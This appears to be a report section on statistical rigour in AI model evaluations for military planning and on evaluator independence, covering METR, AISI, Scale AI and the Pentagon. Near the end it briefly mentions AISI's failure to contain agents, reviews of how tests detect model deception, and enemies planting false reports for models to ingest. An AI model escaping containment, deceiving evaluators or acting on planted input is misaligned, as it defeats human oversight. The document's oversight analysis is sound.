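The right margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

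If the team wants to know only how well the model handles the ten packets, with three runs of each, variation between scenarios doesn't matter. The first term of the variance drops out, and the margin falls from ±0.08 to about ±0.03. A headquarters needs the wider margin because it wants to know how the model will handle the next crisis, which won't be one of the ten. NIST's *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without a significant difference in generalized accuracy.

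The intervals for The Last Ones likewise apply only to that network. Even a thousand runs on it could not show how much success varies between networks.

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that analyses all the AI models and questions together. In a simple version, the chance p that an AI model passes an item depends on its ability, a, and the item's difficulty, d:

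log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

An AI model with an ability of 1 has about a 73 per cent chance of passing an item of difficulty 0, a 50 per cent chance at difficulty 1, and about a 27 per cent chance at difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. For a planning test, the evaluator would add a term for the scenario, because items about the same packet tend to be easy or hard together.

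Keller and colleagues tested this method on 22 models and three public benchmarks. When its assumptions held, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83 per cent on two reasoning tasks. On one, which used small tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which covered logical fallacies, their scores varied less between questions, but they were less consistent on each one. The first task would therefore benefit more from extra questions, and the second from extra runs.

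Defence testers already use mixed models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes an example from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. A drone's radar must locate ships to within 250 metres, and the test runs on six days over a month. Each day's sea and weather affect all of that day's measurements, so a hundred measurements from one calm day give much less information than a hundred spread over six days. The days have the same role as the packets in a planning test.

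No statistical method can make up for having few scenarios. If ten scenarios have a measured spread of 0.13, the true spread could be from about 0.09 to 0.24. The calculation also assumes that the ten scenarios resemble a random sample of the crises a staff might face. But experts chose them, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that their choices were unrepresentative.

### Success once or success every time

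A model that succeeds in 60 per cent of runs has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs (1 − 0.4³), but only a 22 per cent chance of succeeding in all three (0.6³). The first figure is relevant to an opponent who can keep trying until an attack works, and the second to a headquarters that depends on the model every day.

These figures assume that the model has the same 60 per cent chance on every task. A model that always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four would have the same average.

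| | 60% chance on every task | Always passes six tasks, always fails four |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in three runs | 94% | 60% |
| Three successes in three runs | 22% | 60% |

The second model would usually be easier to work with, because a unit could learn which tasks to give to an officer instead. Repeated attempts would help only with the first model. The average doesn't show this difference, so the evaluator has to publish the results for each task.

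Princeton University researchers ran each task five times to measure how consistently models perform. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the accuracy of the models they tested rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent. The researchers note that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. They also recommend reporting the worst outcomes, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count as the same kind of failure in an average.

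Five runs are enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but not that it is reliable. A model that succeeds in all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45 per cent, by the same calculation used for a vehicle with no accidents.

### Comparing one round with the next

Suppose an old model scored 0.50 in the team's spring round and a new model scores 0.60 in the autumn. Between the rounds, the team replaced three of its ten packets and updated its harness. The team then reruns the old model under the autumn conditions and gets 0.53. The changed conditions therefore account for about 0.03 of the apparent gain, and the new model's lead is 0.07.

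The seven packets used in both rounds are anchor tasks, which help explain why the old model's score rose. If its score also rose on the anchors, the new harness probably helped. If it stayed the same there, the three new packets are probably easier. With so few packets, either explanation is tentative.

The team should then compare the models packet by packet. Both will score lower on harder packets, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of the variation between packets. In MA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's scores at low and medium reasoning effort (0.338 and 0.393) each have a margin of about ±0.07. Those intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 0.056, with an interval from 0.031 to 0.080, so the effect is fairly clear.

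Pairing works especially well in that example because it compares a model with itself. Two different models' scores are less correlated across packets, so less of the variation cancels out. If the university team's paired differences have a spread of 0.08 across ten packets, the new model's lead of 0.07 has an interval from about 0.01 to 0.13. If the team had rerun the old model only on the seven anchors, the interval for an equal lead would just include zero. Rerunning the old model on all ten packets is therefore worthwhile, and it takes 30 briefs and costs about $27 in computing.

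Larger sets of short questions allow finer comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that pairing and averaging over runs can together detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) put the same 428 questions to six successive Gemini models and used a mixed model to compare the results. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference reliably takes about 969 independent questions, although the correlation he assumes would require only about 727. Experts could not feasibly write even 727 planning packets, so a planning evaluation can detect only fairly large changes.

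If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the team can only compare the new model's briefs on the anchors with the old model's saved ones, and can't rule out that changes in the harness caused part of the difference.

### When a judge disappears

The judge is also a commercial model, and its developer may withdraw it between rounds. Three judges graded ten of the models in MA-Bench, and replacing GPT-5.6 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge raises all ten scores by between 0.06 and 0.12. If an evaluator made that switch between rounds, a reader comparing the two would think that all ten models had improved.

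Even after subtracting the average rise of 0.09, individual models' scores would still be off by up to 0.03. The team can avoid this error by regrading the saved briefs with the new judge, as the operator of a military network would. Regrading the 600 briefs from a twenty-model round would cost about $300. The team should do this while the old judge is still available, so that it can investigate any brief on which the two judges disagree sharply.

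The new judge also has to pass the same check against human planners. Claude Opus 5 would have been a poor replacement in MA-Bench, because its kappa with the planners' majority was 0.34, compared with 0.54 for GPT-5.6.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a change

Before each round, the team should write down how large a difference it will report as a change in ability. If it sets this threshold after seeing the results, it may choose one that makes them look more interesting.

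Testing a model against itself helps to set the threshold. The team runs one model six times on each packet, splits the runs into two groups of three, and compares the groups as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any difference the team measures is noise. With the run-to-run spread of 0.08 assumed above, the team would report a change when nothing had changed about a third of the time using a threshold of 0.02, and less than 2 per cent of the time using 0.05. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such a test with paired comparisons and bounds fixed in advance, to detect changes between versions of a model.

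The team could then report an improvement only if the paired difference is at least 0.05 and its interval excludes zero. The new model's lead of 0.07 would qualify. To report that ability had not changed, the team should require the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A difference of 0.02 with an interval from −0.04 to 0.08 meets neither condition, so the team should report the result as inconclusive.

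Comparing many models at once produces false alarms. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level. The model in first place has probably had some luck, so its score is likely to fall a little if the evaluation is repeated.

One solution is to compare every model only with a single reference model, which reduces 190 comparisons to 19, and to use Dunnett's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) did this on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the reference, and found no evidence that four other models differed from it.

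A team can also name a few primary comparisons before the round and control the share of false discoveries among them. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a rising limit. With five comparisons and a 5 per cent rate, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.013, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the three smallest count as discoveries. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this method to its main tests and labelled the others exploratory. A team without a statistician can use software such as *evalci* (2026), which handles paired, clustered and multiple comparisons.

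### What a results table should state

Many published results lack the information to do any of this. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark tested. Miller suggests that they also publish the number of questions, the number of groups of related questions and the paired differences between models.

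For a planning evaluation, the minimum could look like this.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and conditions | Exact version, test date, reasoning effort and token budget |
| Size of the test | 10 scenarios, 1,250 items, 3 runs per scenario |
| Score and 95% interval | 0.60 (0.51 to 0.69) |
| What the interval covers | Packets of this kind, not only these ten |
| Change since the last round | +0.07 (0.01 to 0.13), paired with a rerun of the old model |
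| Threshold set beforehand | 0.05 |
| Consistency | Lowest scenario average 0.38, largest gap between runs 0.21 |
| Grader | Judge's exact version, its kappa with planners, and the score from a second judge |
| Refusals | 0 of 30 briefs |

For a cyber range, the table should give the count, such as 3 of 10, because "30 per cent" doesn't show how few runs there were. A separate file should give the score for each scenario, which another team needs to calculate paired differences between its own model and those in the table.

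## Who can run these evaluations independently, and what can they publish?

An evaluator can have a reason to favour one of the models even if it reports every margin of error correctly. Readers can't see this in the scores, so they need to know how independent the evaluator is. They can check this more easily by asking five separate questions than by judging a general claim of independence.

### Five questions about an evaluator

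Suppose the developer of model A offers to help the university team with its next round.

| Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | The team softens its conclusions in the hope of more money |
| Who chooses the tasks and conditions? | The developer suggests dropping the word limit because its model writes long briefs |
| Who controls access to the model? | The developer refuses early access next time if the score is poor |
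| Who may edit or delay the report? | The poor score appears only after the army has signed a contract |
| What else does the evaluator sell, and to whom? | Some of the team also sell planning software to the army |

Good answers to four of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to the other one. Knowing who has an interest in a result helps readers decide what to check, though the interest doesn't prove that the result is wrong. If a developer paid for the test, for example, readers should ask whether the developer also saw the tasks.

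No candidate does well on all five.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Who can hold back results | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers or the White House | The government may also want to promote its AI industry |
| Military test office or college | The defence budget | The defence department | It belongs to the buyer |
| University or think tank | Grants, some from companies | The funder, if the contract allows it | It wants the next grant |
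| Non-profit evaluator | Donations | The developer, if it shares confidential material | It needs developers for access |
| Company | Customers | Customers, if the contract allows it | It may sell to the buyer, the developer or both |

An evaluator can often test a released model as an ordinary customer, so access is less of an obstacle than the table might suggest. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations and marks some, including tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, as having no company involvement. A planning or logistics test of public models needs only customer access. The evaluator needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards, and the armed forces' help to test the version on a military network.

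### Scale AI as author, contractor and government partner

Researchers from Scale AI helped write MA-Bench, and the company has several interests in the subject. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office hired it to develop ways to test language models for military use. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose it to lead Thunderforge, a project to build AI agents for military planning. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale for about $14 billion and hired Scale's founder to lead Meta's AI work.

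Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came first in MA-Bench. There is no public evidence that the stake affected the result, and the main judge was an OpenAI model. But the ranking did depend on the 3,000-word limit, since Claude Opus 5 led without it. There was a good reason for the limit, because scores otherwise rose with length. Even so, an evaluator with a tie to one of the developers should state when it fixed such a limit and which alternatives it had tried.

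Thunderforge creates a different incentive. A company that builds planning agents benefits if a test shows that models write poor briefs in a single attempt, because the army then has more reason to buy the software around the model.

Since the packets, briefs and verdicts are public, a sceptical team can regrade everything with its own judge. But it can't tell from the files whether any developer saw the packets early. A signed statement from Scale would help, and a second set of packets from planners with no tie to Scale would help more.

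Scale also works with the US government's AI testing centre, until recently called CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 they produced their first joint benchmark, DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale tested about 30 models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government should analyse the results and make the decisions, and that Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

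This arrangement handles the choice of subject well, but it places sealed questions with a company partly owned by a developer. If the Pentagon wants a sealed planning test under the same arrangement, it should ask who at Scale can read the tasks and whether those people also work for customers whose models will be tested.

### What developers let evaluators publish

METR's access to Anthropic is the closest any outside evaluator has to a leading developer. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. One of Anthropic's conditions is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the METR team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

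Anthropic can still redact non-public information, as it did in the first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

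The access did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke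 whatever authority METR has. The last objection is probably the most serious, because disclosure lets readers allow for social ties but doesn't protect an evaluator who can lose access after a harsh report.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

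Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's promise but considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable.

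Evaluators can work within a limited scope without losing independence. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods. A team that chooses its own tasks to answer one narrow question may produce more trustworthy results than a team with full access that can publish little of what it sees.

Neither company's programme deals with military planning or logistics. A defence evaluator could still seek the same right as METR to disclose that material was redacted, which would not reveal the developer's secrets. It should be more careful about delays, because the Pentagon aims to adopt new models within 30 days of release, and a report that a developer holds back for 60 days would arrive a month after that deadline. If a delay is unavoidable, the buyer should get a confidential copy at once.

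### Why the US centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told the US testing centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. The story does not establish who gave the order or why.

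The centre and Britain's AISI still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the halt was not immediate or complete. If the centre published results only on foreign models, readers would learn about weaknesses in the models of American companies' rivals but not in the models that US forces use.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

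The British institute has about eight times that budget, and it still publishes. AISI's results on Zero Energy, released on 1 December, concern two American models, so a reader who wants a government's assessment of how well GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network has to rely on AISI. It also published an account of its own failure to contain agents in July, which is a good sign in an evaluator. But AISI is part of the government too, and a later government could silence it in the same way. It also needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models. It does not approve AI for the British armed forces, because the Ministry of Defence has its own policy for that, JSP 936.

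### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

An executive order of 2 June directed US officials to design tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In August a White House official said the testing framework was complete and companies could choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Many details of the process were confidential, according to Tucker (2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

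The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

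The tasks have to stay secret, but the government could publish the rest of the framework, including who runs the tests, what limits the models work under, how many runs they get and what happens after a worrying result. Without this information, a buyer who hears that a model has been through the government's tests can't know what that means. NIST already publishes rules for an evaluation whose data stays sealed.

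### What the law requires of the Pentagon

The main US requirement is Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team for assessing AI models by June 2026 and to produce a department-wide framework by June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. These are internal assessments, and the section gives outside evaluators no right to run or see them. The deadlines are also long enough that, under the 30-day rule, the Pentagon could adopt several generations of a model before the framework exists.

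A testing requirement set in law still has some force that one set by policy lacks. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements unless they are set in statute. They also criticise a June 2026 presidential memorandum for making AI reliability one of its four pillars without naming an office to ensure it or funding the work.

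The military already has a test office with some independence. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the defence secretary and to Congress rather than to the services that buy the weapons. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46. The office also concentrates on large weapons programmes, so it may never examine a commercial model that staff use through a portal.

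The Pentagon's AI office is closer to these models, but it both assesses AI and promotes its adoption. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the office's Responsible AI Division. Officials said the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, and to reduce policy barriers. When a model does badly, an honest assessment slows adoption, and the same people have to decide which matters more.

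The office was also short of staff. As of February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month. The services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work, but three people could hardly have checked many of the results. GAO recommended that the AI office address its workforce needs and define roles in the forum where officials discuss such problems.

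GAO examined management and didn't test any models, but its report shows that a body outside the Pentagon can obtain internal figures and publish criticism. Congress could have test results checked in the same way, by asking GAO to review a sample of the department's assessments and publish how many had errors.

### Should the results be public?

Published results can help an enemy. The models tested in MA-Bench often treated unconfirmed reports as fact, and an enemy who knew that a headquarters relied on such a model could plant reports for it to find. A ranking of open-weight models by their performance on cyber ranges also helps a hostile group choose which one to use.

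How much a published result helps an opponent depends on what the opponent could find out alone. Anyone can buy access to a public model, or download an open-weight one, and test it on invented documents. A published score saves a capable state a few weeks of work. It saves a small group more, which is a reason to be more careful with detailed results on cyberattacks than with results on planning. An opponent can't easily discover which model a headquarters uses, how the armed forces have changed it, or which mistakes its officers fail to notice, so those facts deserve protection.

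Secrecy harms the armed forces as well as the public. Outsiders can't find mistakes in secret results or sealed tasks. Officers in one service may repeat a test that another service has already done. Companies can still advertise their own scores, so buyers hear mostly from the sellers. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where US government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

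A reasonable default would be to publish results for public models on fictional scenarios, and to keep results secret when they concern a system in military use or would give an attacker working instructions. Before each round of testing, the evaluator should decide which results fall into each group. If an evaluator normally publishes every score but says nothing about one model, readers will guess that the model did unusually well or badly.

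### Reporting in layers

An evaluator can write several versions of the same report for readers with different access rights. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A defence evaluation could use the following versions.

| Layer | Readers | Contents |
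|---|---|---|
| Public report | Anyone | Scores and intervals, exact model versions, methods, conflicts of interest, released scenarios |
| Restricted report | Buyers, auditors and the developer under agreement | Full transcripts and results for each item; sealed scenarios for auditors only |
| Classified annex | Cleared staff | Results for the version in military use, real plans and data, weaknesses an enemy could exploit |

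The public report should be understandable without the other two, and its conclusions should not be more favourable than theirs. An auditor with access to all three can confirm this in a sentence without revealing anything secret.

The public layer also needs a form that a busy official can read, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers one. Its system combines information about a test, a model and a run into one record and displays it in two ways. Researchers see the settings and which ones are missing. Other readers see plain statements, such as a note that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model. They also see three fixed fields: what the test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

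Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Developers documented their results less well than outsiders documented theirs. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so most results could not be compared with another party's. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling error.

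A card for the university team's planning test could read as follows.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What it measures | How many of the experts' requirements a model's brief meets |
| Main caveat | Ten fictional scenarios, and no proof yet that a higher score means a better plan |
| Intended for | Choosing which models to test further, not approving one for operations |
| Who paid | A research council; no money from developers or defence companies |
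| Who chose the tasks | The team, with two outside planners |
| Access | Public versions, bought at the normal price |
| Who could change the report | Developers had 14 days to point out errors; one asked for a correction, which the team made |
| Other business | One planner advises a company that sells logistics software |
| Withheld | Seven sealed scenarios, and a comparison with the version on a military network |

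The top three fields come from Evaluation Cards, and most of the others answer the five questions about independence. The added fields are needed because Evaluation Cards sorts evaluators only into first-party, third-party and collaborative, and relies on evaluators' own reports about themselves. MA-Bench would probably count as third-party, and readers would not learn from that label that the winning model's developer owned a large part of the company behind the test.
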